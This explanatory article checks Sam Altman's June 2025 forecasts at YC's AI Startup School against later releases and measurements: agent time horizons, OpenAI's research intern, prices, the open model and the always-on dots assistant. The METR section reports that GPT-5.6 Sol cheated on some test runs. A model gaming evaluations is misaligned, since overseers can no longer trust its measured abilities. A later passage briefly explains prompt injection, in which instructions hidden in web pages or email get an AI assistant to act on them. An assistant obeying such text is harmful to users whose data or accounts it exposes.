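# Sam Altman's forecasts at YC's AI Startup School, June 2025, and how they have fared

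## What Altman said on 16 June 2025 and how it can be checked

Sam Altman is the chief executive of OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT. On 16 June 2025 he spoke with Garry Tan, the head of the startup accelerator Y Combinator (YC), at AI Startup School, a conference in San Francisco for students and recent graduates. Much of the 43-minute conversation was advice about starting companies, but Altman also forecast AI agents that take over office tasks, an assistant that is always running, new devices, useful robots, faster science and, "in 10 or 20 years", superintelligence. He gave dates for hardly any of these forecasts. In the weeks before the talk he had made several similar forecasts with dates, and the two sets are easy to confuse.

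### The speaker, the host and the audience

YC gives young companies money and coaching in return for a small share of each. Altman took part in its first batch in 2005, as a university sophomore, and was its president from 2014 to 2019, according to the biography in OpenAI's *Event Replay* (2026). He co-founded OpenAI in 2015, while he was president of YC, the job Tan has now.

AI Startup School was a new event. Y Combinator's announcement, *Join us at AI Startup School*, offered 2,000 hand-picked students and recent graduates two free days of talks and up to $500 each towards a flight. The other speakers included Elon Musk, Satya Nadella of Microsoft and Jared Kaplan of Anthropic. Reports of the audience size differ. Kumar (2026) wrote in *Providence To San Francisco*, a student's account of the event, that 2,500 invitations were sent and that the venue was a warehouse on a pier. Tan spoke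 on stage of 3,000 people. According to MENA Startup Digest's *Y Combinator’s Startup School 2026 Draws More Than 6,000 AI Founders*, YC later described its 2026 edition, where Altman spoke again to a crowd of more than 6,000, as over three times larger, which would put the 2025 audience nearer 2,000.

OpenAI sells access to its models and Altman's audience were potential customers, so his forecast that models will get better and cheaper was also a sales pitch. "We want to be a platform for other people to build stuff," he told them. He floated a store for apps or agents inside ChatGPT, and a "sign in with OpenAI" that would let people use their personalised model in a startup's product. He also asked the audience not to build a rival to ChatGPT.

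The host had a stake too. YC's research arm seeded OpenAI in 2016, and Gruber (2026), citing an unnamed source, put YC's holding at about 0.6%, worth over $5 billion at OpenAI's valuation in spring 2026. *Y Combinator CEO Garry Tan Discussed OpenAI Board Role*, by Mascarenhas, reports that Tan had held preliminary talks about joining OpenAI's board. These ties don't bear on whether the forecasts were right, but they fit the tone of the interview, in which Tan challenged none of the forecasts and asked for a date only once, about the assistant.

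### What existed that week

The main model discussed in the talk was OpenAI's o3, a reasoning model, which is a language model trained to work through a problem at length before it answers. Altman said that o3 had cost five times as much a week earlier, which matches the 80% price cut that the blogger Zvi noted at the time in *The Dream of a Gentle Singularity*.

OpenAI also had three early agents, which are AI systems that take a task, work through many steps with tools such as a browser or a code editor, and return a result. Codex wrote software, deep research searched the web and wrote a report, and Operator did routine tasks in a web browser. Shortly before Operator's release in January 2025, Dyos (2025) described it as able to write code and book travel. Altman compared using Codex or deep research to having "a very junior employee" who can work for a short time.

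Altman's favourite release of the year was memory, which lets ChatGPT carry what it has learned about a user from one conversation into the next. He also thought OpenAI's products would start supporting MCP that same day. MCP is a standard way of connecting models to outside data and tools. OpenAI had announced in May that it would buy io, the hardware company of the former Apple designer Jony Ive, but there was no device yet, and Altman declined to tell the audience what they were making.

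Altman thought existing products used only a small part of what AI models could do, and he called this gap a "product overhang". He said founders would have a huge amount left to build even if the models stopped improving.

AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, which OpenAI's charter defines as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. In their dealings with each other, OpenAI and its investor Microsoft had instead tied the term to $100 billion in profit, according to a press report that The Washington Times (2025) cited that June. Superintelligence means AI well beyond human ability. Altman gave no test for it on stage, but he has since offered some. One, reported by Windows Central, is whether a system would do a better job as US president than any person, even a person with AI to help.

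### The forecasts as he spoke them

Two public transcripts can be used to check the wording. The Singju Post published one with speaker labels. The other, Metacast's *Sam Altman* (2025), is machine-made and has no labels, but it includes some words missing from the first, such as Tan's question about what had surprised Altman most in models like o3, which prompted the remark about product overhang. The Transcripts differ in places. Altman hoped for a computer that would make judgment calls "about when I have to do it" in one and "about why not to do it" in the other, so that phrase is unreliable. The quotations below are the same in both, apart from punctuation.

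| Subject | Altman's words | Date given | What the outcome depends on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agents | "I think this is going to go quite far" | None | OpenAI's releases and its rivals', and how far employers take them up |
| Always-on assistant | "it'll be running all the time" | None | OpenAI's releases |
| New device | "You'll have special new devices" | None | OpenAI's releases |
| Robots | "in a few years robots will start to do super useful stuff" | "A few years" | Mostly the wider world |
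| Cheaper models | "The cost of the APIs are going to keep falling quite dramatically" | None | OpenAI's prices and its rivals' |
| Open model | "We have an open source model coming out soon" | "Soon" | OpenAI's releases |
| AI for science | "AI for science is what I'm personally most excited about" | None; Tan had asked about the next 10 to 20 years | The wider world, including OpenAI |
| Pace of progress | "we'll be able to maintain the same rate of progress" | Five more years, so to mid-2030 | The whole industry |
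| Superintelligence | "we'll have like unimaginable super intelligence" | In place "in 10 or 20 years" | The whole industry |

An API is the connection through which other companies pay to use a model in their own software. An open model is one people can download and run on their own machines.

The last column matters because Altman could make some of these forecasts come true himself. When the head of a company says an open model is coming soon, he is announcing a product. If the model then appears, he has kept to a plan, which is easier than predicting what robot makers or scientists will do.

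Several entries are less firm than they look in a table. Altman said that an assistant of this sort was where OpenAI would "hopefully" go. When Tan asked when AI would reach the level of *Her*, the 2013 film about a man and his AI companion, Altman answered "gradually" and said that if he had a date in mind he would probably share it. The line about science expresses a hope, and he followed it with a conditional claim that the gains would compound if AI could vastly increase the rate of discovery. His remark about sending a free humanoid robot to buyers of the most expensive ChatGPT subscription described a world he would be excited to see and was not a forecast.

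Altman was fairly specific about the kind of work he had in mind for agents. He said much of the world's work happens at a computer in chunks of a few hours, after which someone decides whether the result is good enough. This was much more modest than his comments on a podcast in January, when Dyos reported that he looked ahead to agents doing what would normally take "a whole organization over many years".

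Altman expected AI to advance for five more years at the same rate as in the previous five, but he gave no unit for measuring that rate. The rough baseline for this forecast is GPT-3, a language model that OpenAI had opened to outside developers almost exactly five years earlier. Altman called it barely usable and said that the field had since reached "PhD level intelligence in most areas". He thought that little of the science remained to be worked out.

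Altman also made smaller predictions. When Tan described software that an AI would write on the spot whenever a user needed it, Altman replied, "That's going to happen." He wanted a single model that could reason hard and generate live video, and said that GPT-5, which was not yet out, would not fully achieve this.

### What "10 or 20 years" meant

Altman's statement about superintelligence describes the world of 2035 to 2045. Tan had asked what personally excited Altman most when he looked "ahead 10 to 20 years", and he answered with what people would have by then, unless something went hugely wrong. He gave no year for the first superintelligence, so it could arrive earlier and the statement would still be true.

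Altman did not promise superintelligence within a few years on this stage, contrary to a common summary of the talk, but his other statements suggest he expected it before 2035. Six days earlier he had written that humanity was "close to building digital superintelligence". In "The Intelligence Age", a September 2024 essay that Tan praised during the interview, he had written that it was possible "in a few thousand days" (Morris, 2024, *Sam Altman says AI superintelligence could be just ‘a few thousand days’*), adding that "it may take longer, but I'm confident we'll get there" (Fox Business, *Open AI CEO says AI 'superintelligence' is coming sooner than you think*). Three thousand days after that essay falls in December 2032. By September 2025 he was speaking of AI surpassing human intelligence by 2030 (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025, *Sam Altman thinks AI will surpass human intelligence by 2030*).

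Some of the confusion comes from the video itself. It opens with three excerpts from later in the conversation, which The Singju Post prints as one unbroken speech. In that version, the superintelligence line comes right after Altman recalls recruiting for OpenAI when 99% of the world thought its founders were crazy, and Tan's question is missing. The full exchange comes much later, near the 32-minute mark, where YC's chapter list, as reposted in Lifeboat Foundation's *Sam Altman*, places "AI for Science".

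Tan had also interviewed Altman in November 2024. Altman's line about AGI, "We basically know what to go do", which Lockwood includes in a timeline of his statements, comes from that interview, not the Startup School talk.

### The forecasts that had dates

Altman's best-known dated list is in his essay *The Gentle Singularity*, published on 10 June 2025. He wrote that 2025 had "seen the arrival of agents that can do real cognitive work", that 2026 would "likely" bring systems that can figure out novel insights, and that 2027 "may" bring robots that can do tasks in the real world. The first item reports something that had already happened, and his confidence drops with each later year. Zvi called it a bold prediction, "modulo the 'may'" and depending on what counts as a novel insight or a task in the real world. That seems right, because factory robots had already been doing some real-world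 tasks for decades.

Most of the attention that week went to the essay's opening, where Altman wrote that "the takeoff has started". Takeoff is the phase in which AI begins to speed up its own improvement, and *Past the event horizon?* (Kahn, 2025) reported heated arguments online over whether it had begun. Later in the essay, Altman made the narrower claim that AI tools were helping researchers build better AI. He called this "a larval version of recursive self-improvement" and acknowledged that it was not the same as a system rewriting its own code without human help.

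He had given much the same list five weeks earlier at AI Ascent, an event held by the venture capital firm Sequoia on 2 May, according to Sequoia's *AI Ascent 2025*. Someone in the audience asked where most of the value would come from over the next 12 months. Altman answered that 2025 would be a year of agents doing work, above all coding, according to Sequoia's transcript, *LIVE*. He expected AIs to discover new things in 2026, and maybe to make "some very large scientific discoveries" or help people make them. He expected robots to go "from a curiosity to a serious economic creator of value" in 2027. He called all of this an off-the-top-of-his-head guess. This list is harder to satisfy than the essay's, since a system can have a novel insight without making a very large discovery, and a robot can do tasks without creating much economic value.

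Between these two, on 2 June, Altman spoke at the Snowflake Summit, a data industry conference. He said he would bet on agents helping to discover new knowledge "next year", but only "in some limited cases, at least in some small ways". The headline of BigDATAwire's report, *AI Agents To Drive Scientific Discovery Within a Year, Altman Predicts* (2025), included the timeframe but omitted these qualifications.

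Within seven weeks, Altman had made overlapping forecasts on four occasions, with different dates and different standards for success. A fair test has to hold each one to its own words. Vague wording should be given its plain meaning, so "soon" for a product means months, and "a few years" from mid-2025 ends somewhere between 2028 and 2030. A date given on one occasion should be used to judge only the forecast made on that occasion. For example, if robots could do household chores at the end of 2027 but earned almost nothing, the guess at Sequoia would have failed and the essay's forecast of what "may" happen would have come true, while the "few years" of the Startup School talk would not yet have passed.

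## Agents that take on hours of work

Altman told the audience in June 2025 that ChatGPT had long been a replacement for Google, and that at its best it could put together about "half an hour worth of Google queries", according to The Singju Post's transcript. He based his forecast that agents would "go quite far" on a comparison with a very junior employee and on how much computer work comes in chunks of a few hours. Fore (2025) reported in *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman says AI is ready for entry-level jobs* that he had also made the junior-employee comparison earlier that month.

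"Quite far" is too vague to measure, but the forecast can be tested on few-hour chunks of work. The test is whether agents can finish them well enough for the person who assigned them to accept the result, and in how many kinds of work. By late 2026, the best agents finished most self-contained software tasks of a few hours. When given the everyday work of OpenAI's own researchers, they finished a little under half of it without help.

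### What OpenAI released

OpenAI released ChatGPT agent, which merged Operator and deep research, on 17 July 2025, a month after the talk. GPT-5 followed on 7 August, and new versions came every few months after that. METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do, logs the models it has tested in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. It added GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November 2025, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.3-Codex in February 2026 and GPT-5.4 in April, and it evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol in June.

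OpenAI was still training GPT-6 Astra in August 2026, after a security incident had led it to pause part of that work for two weeks. Customers had the model by November. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* reports that the research group Epoch AI gave Astra 166 points on its general index of ability, compared with 162 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 still led Astra on software engineering.

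Codex, first released in April 2025, became the main product for this kind of work. OpenAI wrote in *Codex is becoming a productivity tool for everyone* (2026) that Codex had more than 5 million weekly users by 2 June 2026, over six times as many as in February. About a fifth were office workers who weren't developers, and their number was growing more than three times as fast as the number of developers.

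People also gave Codex bigger jobs. Johnston, Holtz and colleagues (2026), in *The Shift to Agentic AI*, used an automated pipeline to estimate how long each Codex request would take an experienced person. In the first half of 2026, the share of individual users who submitted at least one task of more than eight hours rose nearly tenfold. More than 10% of users ran three or more agents at once at some point each week. These figures count what people asked for, so they are evidence of growing trust in the agents but don't measure how often the work was usable.

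### What a 50% time horizon measures

METR's measure of task length is the closest to a direct test of the few-hour claim. METR pays skilled professionals to do a set of tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and records how long their successful attempts take. It then has an AI agent attempt each task six times and fits a curve relating the agent's chance of success to the human time. The 50% time horizon is the human time at which the agent has a 50% chance of success. It measures task difficulty, not the agent's working time, which is usually several times shorter than a person's on the tasks the agent completes.

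The curve has a simple form. If a task takes a person time t, the agent's chance of success is

p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

where h is the 50% horizon and b sets how quickly success falls off as tasks get longer. METR put o3's 50% horizon at 1 hour 32 minutes and its 80% horizon at only 20 minutes, according to figures that a forum user copied out in tdo (2025), in *tdko's Shortform*. Those two points give a b of about 0.9, and so a chance of roughly 35% on a three-hour task. When Altman spoke, then, the leading OpenAI model was failing at most software tasks of the length he had in mind, even tidy ones.

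Later models did much better. The table's figures for Anthropic's models come from Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, and those for the two latest OpenAI models come from eWeek (2026) and Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*.

| Model | When METR reported on it | 50% time horizon | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI o3 | April 2025 | 1 hour 32 minutes | tdo |
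| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 2 hours 17 minutes | tdo |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | December 2025 | About 5 hours | Cotra |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | About 12 hours | Cotra |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | June 2026 | 11.3 to over 270 hours | eWeek |
| GPT-6 Astra | November 2026 | About a working week | Faisal |

If a working week is 40 hours, Astra's horizon is about 26 times o3's. METR originally estimated that horizons had doubled roughly every seven months, according to a review of the method on the blog emptysqua.re. Faisal put the recent doubling time at 3.6 months. Even Cotra, who works at METR, had expected less. In January 2026, Cotra guessed that the best horizon would be about 24 hours by the end of the year, with a one-in-five chance of more than 40.

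The estimates for individual models are much less certain than the trend. For Opus 4.6, the 95% confidence interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. The estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol depends on how METR counts the runs in which the model cheated. It was 11.3 hours if they counted as failures and more than 270 hours, far outside the range METR trusted, if they counted as successes. METR (2026) did not treat any one figure as settled, and it disclosed that OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve its report.

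METR then added much longer tasks, and *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported results on 20 November. Most of the human times in the new set are estimates, because few people have done a week-long test. ErnestScribbler (2026) reran METR's analysis with the uncertainty in human times included, in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version, but a systematic error in the human times could shift a horizon by a factor of 2.3 either way. An error that large would put Astra's horizon somewhere between 17 and 92 hours, which is still well beyond a few hours.

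The doublings may also differ in how much progress they represent. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026), a statistical study of 228 tasks and 26 AI systems, found that 2-minute and 30-minute tasks were almost equally hard for AI. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. That easy stretch can't explain the progress since o3, which came after it.

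METR's tasks leave out a lot of what makes office work hard. They come with complete instructions and an automatic check, and the people METR timed were new to the problem. METR warns that an eight-hour horizon does not mean AI can do eight hours of an experienced employee's job. Its November update included some tasks that need judgment, and agents did worse on them. METR also asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff found none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The best design, from Anthropic's Opus 5.5, was rated "borderline above the bar", whereas a year earlier every model had been clearly below it.

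### Paid projects and office tasks

The Remote Labor Index comes closer to the test Altman described, in which a person decides whether the work is good enough. Mazeika and colleagues introduced it in October 2025. Agents attempt real freelance projects that clients had paid for, and evaluators judge whether each result is at least as good as the human professional's. The score is the share of projects that pass.

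When the index appeared, four months after the talk, the best agent scored 2.5%, falling short of the professional on more than 97 projects in 100. Claude Opus 4.5 and the later models in the table above came out afterward, so the score does not show what agents can do in late 2026. The index is a strict test of Altman's forecast because a freelance project can take much longer than a few hours, and an agent gets no credit for completing most of one.

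Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested agents running on six much newer models on real office tasks from Epoch AI, and none met the standard Epoch expects of an employee. Altman had claimed only that agents worked at the level of a very junior employee, so this doesn't refute him, but it suggests that a supervisor still has plenty to correct.

### OpenAI's research intern

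In October 2025 OpenAI set a goal of building an automated research intern by September 2026. On 6 September 2026 it announced in *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* that it had met this goal. OpenAI defines a research intern as AI that "can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction", including some that would take an experienced researcher a few days.

Much of the evidence was about how heavily OpenAI's researchers used agents. At the start of 2026, the median researcher used them modestly. By mid-August, the median researcher was using more than $600 of computing a day, at the prices OpenAI charges customers, and one in ten was using more than $7,000. Until June, the research organisation's agents ran for fewer hours in total than its staff worked. By mid-August, they ran for 3.1 eight-hour days for every human workday.

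The figure counts how long agents run, so an agent that runs all night and fails adds more to it than one that solves the problem in ten minutes. It doesn't mean that each researcher has three extra colleagues, a misreading that *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here* (Jungco, 2026) discusses.

As a sign of what the agents achieved, OpenAI also reported that its researchers were each running more experiments than at any time since tracking began in January 2025, though the company noted that it also had far more computing power. Several teams that held office hours to help colleagues fix their experiments saw attendance fall as people took such problems to agents, and one team stopped holding the sessions. High-level planning remained a tiny part of what agents produced.

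Success rates rose between January and July on tasks of several lengths, according to an AI classifier that OpenAI ran over its researchers' sessions. But over the preceding six months, a person had stepped in at least once in more than half of the successful four- to eight-hour tasks. This roughly fits Altman's comparison to a junior employee, who can get through a day's work if someone checks in.

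OpenAI's follow-up, *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier*, came out on 18 November and covered work that agents did without help. In October they completed 46% of two-to-four-hour tasks this way, up from 23% in March, and 35% of four-to-eight-hour tasks, up from 13%, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026). Agents succeeded at 79% of attempts to monitor training runs but only 25% of attempts to write the code that runs finished models for users. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reported that some researchers' agents were using up to $23,000 of computing a day.

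Fortune (2026) noted that OpenAI had met its goal "according to its own metrics", and Gear Live (2026) objected that OpenAI had set the goal, defined it, taken the measurements and judged the result. The definition is also very lenient because it requires no particular success rate, so a system that finishes one in three of the tasks it covers arguably "can carry out" tasks of that kind. The text of the September post gives no success rate for tasks that take a few days, the hardest part of the definition.

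The figures are still useful because they compare OpenAI's agents with its own earlier ones. A classifier that is too lenient would inflate the results for both March and October, so it would not by itself produce a near tripling between them. Some of the rise may have come from researchers getting better at choosing what to delegate. OpenAI also published unflattering numbers, such as the 25%, and wrote that research as a whole probably wasn't speeding up as much as these measures. The data are much stronger evidence that the agents improved quickly at assigned tasks than that the word "intern" fits them.

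These figures also suggest how far METR's tests are from daily work. If agents complete 46% of two-to-four-hour tasks unaided, their 50% horizon on OpenAI's own research work is probably two or three hours, against about a week on METR's tasks. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, made the comparison at 80% success and found that estimates based on METR's chart were 33 times longer than OpenAI's internal figure. He concluded that such charts badly overstate what AI can do in practice. Some of the gap arises because a researcher's request may depend on months of context that METR deliberately strips out. The shorter figure is the relevant one for Altman's forecast, though, because he was talking about the work people actually do. A horizon of two or three hours at 50% success matches his "few hour chunks" almost exactly.

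### Cheaper models and an open one

An agent that works for hours uses a great deal of computing, so Altman's forecast that prices would keep falling "quite dramatically" supports his forecast about agents. OpenAI charges by the token, a fragment of a word, and in June 2025 it cut the price of o3 from $10 to $2 per million tokens read and from $40 to $8 per million written. The cost of a job that reads a million tokens and writes 100,000 fell from $14 to $2.80.

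GPT-5 was released that August at $1.25 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens, which brings the cost of the same job down by another fifth, to $2.25. Its METR horizon was also 50% longer. The price of a given ability fell quickly, but much of the gain came as a better model at a similar price. Total bills rose, as the $600 a day at OpenAI suggests, because people gave agents more to do.

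The open model Altman had promised "soon" came out on 5 August 2025, seven weeks after the talk, in two sizes under the name gpt-oss. OpenAI said the larger nearly matched o4-mini, one of its own reasoning models from that spring, and could run on a single data-centre graphics card, while the smaller could run on a computer with 16 GB of memory. Altman had told the audience that they would be able to run "incredibly powerful models locally" and would be astonished. He was right about the timing and roughly right about the ability, though it is harder to check whether anyone was astonished.

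### The product overhang

Altman returned to YC's Startup School in July 2026 and said a coding agent could now build in about seven minutes what had taken his first startup three months, according to the newsletter The AI Corner. Three months of full-time work is around 500 hours, far beyond anything METR has measured. His remark fairly describes how little work a first version now takes, but it is a poor guide to how long a task agents can handle, because his small team in 2005 had to work out what the product should be and had none of the ready-made software that an agent can now draw on.

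If building products is now that easy, the gap Altman called the product overhang should be closing. It has largely closed inside OpenAI. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI says 98% of its employees now use Codex agents* that use among non-developers had grown 137-fold. Johnston and colleagues found that the median employee in a legal role produced 13 times as much text with Codex and ChatGPT in June 2026 as in November 2025.

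Johnston and colleagues saw a similar shift towards agents outside OpenAI, above all within organisations, but adoption there was lower and more uneven.

Altman may have been right about the overhang, and it may have grown because models have improved faster than companies have changed how they work. OpenAI took this view in *AI progress and recommendations* (2025), where it wrote that most of the world still thought of AI as "chatbots and better search". Alternatively, many companies may have considered agents and sensibly decided that a tool that fails half the time on real tasks costs too much to supervise. This second explanation fits the results from Epoch and from OpenAI's own researchers, and it would make the overhang smaller than the test scores imply. Both explanations are probably true to some extent. The nearly universal use of Codex inside OpenAI fits either, since the company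 has plenty of the coding work that agents do best and staff who are unusually willing to try them.

In an August 2026 interview with the podcaster David Senra, Altman admitted that he had misjudged how fast AI would change things.

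## An always-on assistant, a new device and robots

Altman also described an assistant that, unlike Codex and OpenAI's other work agents, would act without waiting for someone to give it a task. When Tan remarked that ChatGPT's memory made it feel like talking to someone who knew him, Altman said memory pointed towards an "entity that gets to know you", connects to everything a user has and runs all the time. It would message the user or do things for them at the right times, according to The Singju Post's transcript.

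Altman said that memory already provided a little of what *Her* depicted. A little more would come when the assistant ran in the background and sent people things, and a lot more when OpenAI shipped its first device. He then partly took this back, saying that the key to *Her* was an AI that could run in the background and feel like a companion, not "the little piece of hardware". OpenAI released a background assistant in September 2026, fifteen months after the talk. Press reports put the device's release in early 2027.

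### The parts of the assistant

Most of the dates below come from OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes*. The memory date comes from LatestLY and refers to the upgrade that came before the talk.

| Altman's words | Release | Date | What became of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| "gets to know you" | Improved memory | 10 April 2025 | Began updating itself automatically in June 2026 |
| "proactively helping you" | Pulse, a daily briefing | 25 September 2025 | Withdrawn in mid-2026 in favour of scheduled tasks |
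| "connects to all your stuff" | Connectors, then an app directory | October and December 2025 | Grew into a directory of plugins |
| "new kinds of web browsers" | Atlas | By October 2025 | Withdrawn, with a shutdown date of 9 August 2026 |
| "looking at your stuff" | Computer History, a log of activity on a Mac | 13 August 2026 | Optional, and off by default |
| "running all the time" | Dots | 29 September 2026 | On Plus, Pro, Business and Enterprise plans |
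| "know when to send you a message" | Text messages from dots | 28 October 2026 | Began as a US test for Pro subscribers |
| "special new devices" | None yet | | Reportedly early 2027 |

Pulse was an early attempt at sending people messages they hadn't asked for. It did research overnight, using a person's memory, past chats and feedback, and delivered short summaries the next day. OpenAI warned that Pulse might offer tips for a project the user had already finished. OpenAI dropped Atlas, its web browser, to put the same abilities into ChatGPT and Codex. The withdrawals of Pulse and Atlas don't count against Altman's forecast, because their functions moved to other products. They suggest that in mid-2025 OpenAI knew roughly what the assistant should do but not yet what form it should take.

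An assistant of this kind has to read a user's accounts and notice when something in them changes. ChatGPT gained connectors for Notion, Linear and Slack in October 2025, but these mainly brought information into a conversation the user had started. Scheduled tasks, which OpenAI overhauled in June 2026, could check connected apps for changes, but no more than once an hour. From 25 August a new Gmail or Slack message could start a task directly. On 29 September OpenAI also let plugins start tasks by sending a notice through MCP, the standard Altman had mentioned on stage, when something changed in a connected app.

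The app store and shared sign-in that Altman floated on stage have both arrived. Apps in ChatGPT launched in October 2025 at DevDay, OpenAI's annual developer conference, according to Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI CEO Sam Altman About DevDay*. The app directory followed on 18 December, and Sign in with ChatGPT began rolling out in July 2026. The personalised model that was meant to come with the sign-in has not arrived. Signing in shares a user's name, email address and profile picture, but no conversations or memory. Some subscribers can also use their ChatGPT usage allowance in other companies' apps, starting with about 15 partners, according to *Vibe Check* (Shipper, 2026).

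### Dots

OpenAI combined most of these pieces in dots, which it announced at DevDay on 29 September 2026. A dot is an agent that keeps working between conversations. Keverenge (2026) reported in *OpenAI's answer to Meta Muse is a cute AI agent* that each dot has its own cloud computer and browser, runs on GPT-6 Astra and can connect to more than 4,000 apps. Users can reach the same dot through ChatGPT, Slack or Microsoft Teams. They give it a goal, connect the apps it needs and decide what it may do without asking.

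Taken literally, Altman's forecast that "it'll be running all the time" came true that day. The assistant was not "integrated on every other service", though 4,000 apps and a browser that can log in to websites cover many of them. As with the open model, most of the credit is for carrying out a plan.

凤凰网's *OpenAI把主动型个人助理Dots推向ChatGPT Plus用户，可盯账单降价并在授权后付款* (2026), a Chinese news report, cites TechCrunch as saying that OpenAI launched dots in response to three similar products already in use: Instinct, Meta's Muse and Fo. Altman was therefore right about his own company and also about where the industry was going, which is the more impressive part of the forecast.

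The main obstacle to a wider release was computing power. Altman told Ortiz (2026, *Dots opens up*) that dots needed a lot of it, and that starting small would also help OpenAI learn how people used them. At first, a dot on a personal account required a Pro subscription, which starts at $100 a month (Keverenge, 2026, *OpenAI brings its always-on Dots AI agents to ChatGPT Plus users worldwide*). Nine weeks later, on 2 December, OpenAI added dots to the $20 Plus plan, a change it credited to more efficient models.

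Altman said on stage in 2025 that no one would be happier than OpenAI if half of ChatGPT's workload could move onto people's own devices. A dot instead adds to the load on OpenAI's data centres, because it keeps working there after its user closes the app. That may explain why the Free and Go plans still have no dot, according to Thesis9's *Does ChatGPT Plus Have a Dot Now?* (2026). An always-on assistant is therefore on sale but does not yet come with every ChatGPT plan. OpenAI's *DevDay 2026 Recap* (2026) gives a total of 1.2 billion weekly users for ChatGPT and the company's other products.

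### Knowing when to speak and when to act

The assistant Altman described needs good judgment, which is harder to achieve than running all the time. He told the audience that using his phone felt like walking through Times Square and getting bumped into, with notifications popping up everywhere. He wanted a computer that "mostly melts away", that he could trust to get things done and to interrupt him only when it should. An always-on assistant with poor judgment would make the problem worse by adding another source of notifications.

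There is little evidence yet on whether dots have this judgment. The examples in OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT* are all successes. In one, a dot finds that a television bought a few weeks earlier is now $300 cheaper, checks the shop's price-match policy and starts a refund request once the user approves. Ortiz, who had been sceptical of such agents, set up a dot on a whim and was amazed by what it flagged without further instructions. Ortiz's scepticism makes this report useful, but it is one person's experience. Nobody has published how often dots interrupt people unnecessarily or miss something important.

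The underlying models have had less encouraging results on ShellBench, which draws on more than 10 million anonymised real interactions to measure how well models handle everyday agent tasks. The most advanced models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta failed more than a third of the time, according to 凤凰网's summary of a TechCrunch report from November 2026. ShellBench did not test dots, which have tools and memory that could make them better or worse than the models alone. Still, a failure rate that high matters more for an assistant that acts unprompted, because people usually look at work they asked for but may not know a background task exists until it has gone wrong.

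OpenAI has responded by requiring the user's permission. A dot can pay for things in the United States through ChatGPT Wallet, but each time the user has to check the item, the total and the card, then confirm with a face or fingerprint scan. This rule is sensible for a new product, but it is some way short of "I trust you to, like, go off and do all those things". A new activity view lets people see, stop or redirect what their dots are doing in the background, though OpenAI is again assuming that they will want to look.

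People may soon give AI assistants more control. In September 2026 OpenAI reported that over 70% of those using its health feature had chosen to let ChatGPT use their connected data without asking each time. But that permission is for reading data, and people may be slower to let an assistant spend money or write to a colleague.

Giving an assistant access to everything also creates a security problem. In a prompt injection attack, someone hides instructions in a web page or an email, hoping an AI system will read and obey them. An assistant that reads all of a person's mail and can also send messages is an obvious target. OpenAI's Lockdown Mode, which it opened to all logged-in users in June 2026, lowers the risk of data theft by restricting live web browsing, agent mode and file downloads. Users who want the strongest protection therefore have to give up much of what makes an always-on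 assistant useful.

OpenAI plans to give each dot its own email address and have dots join meetings, where they would take notes and answer questions privately. Both features would bring the assistant closer to Altman's description and into contact with people who never chose to use it.

### One model that reasons, codes and makes video

Altman expected the assistant to run on a single model. Asked what would happen when OpenAI's reasoning models merged with its image and sound models, he said the company "eventually" wanted one integrated model that would reason at length when a question needed it, write a new app for a single user on the spot, or produce live, interactive video.

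He was right that GPT-5 would fall short of this, though as OpenAI's chief executive he was in a good position to know. OpenAI released it seven weeks later as a fast model and a slower reasoning model, with a router in ChatGPT to choose between them. It put video generation in a separate app, Sora, and has since retreated from that product.

By October 2026 ChatGPT still combined several specialised models in one interface. GPT-Live-1 handled spoken conversation and could listen and talk at the same time, which is closer to *Her* than anything OpenAI had in 2025. When it launched in July it could not accept video or a shared screen, so subscribers who wanted those had to use the older voice mode. From September it could pass harder questions to GPT-5.6 or GPT-6 Astra. A separate product, ChatGPT Images 2.5, generated pictures.

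Apps built on the spot have come furthest. On 7 October 2026 OpenAI introduced Intelligent UI, which lets GPT-6 answer a question by building a small interactive tool, such as a calculator, a bill splitter or a game. GPT-6 can also start answering while it is still thinking. This is a modest version of what Altman described, but it supports his unhedged prediction about software written when it is needed, "That's going to happen." Altman also wanted the same model to do the hardest thinking and build such tools, but the Pro reasoning option, which is meant for that thinking and runs on Astra, does not support Intelligent UI.

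Combining everything into one model may also have become less urgent, because users may not notice or care that there are several if one can call on another quickly enough. But this can't provide interactive live video until some model can generate it well and cheaply. The forecast is unfulfilled, but it can't yet be called wrong because Altman gave no date for the integrated model.

### The device

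OpenAI's hardware plans began in public with its purchase of io, Jony Ive's startup, for $6.5 billion, the figure in TechSpot's *OpenAI's mysterious ChatGPT device is a $300+ doughnut-shaped smart speaker*. On stage a few weeks later Altman said that the past 50 years had brought only two big revolutions in computer interfaces, the keyboard, mouse and screen, and then touch on phones. He hoped to show people "a different way to have computers". That is as much as he would confirm. The details since then come from the press:

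- In February 2026 The Information reported a smart speaker with a camera, planned for early 2027, which would learn about its users and their surroundings. MacRumors' *Jony Ive's First OpenAI Device Will Be Smart Speaker With Camera* (2026) relayed this and added that OpenAI was developing a lamp and considering glasses.
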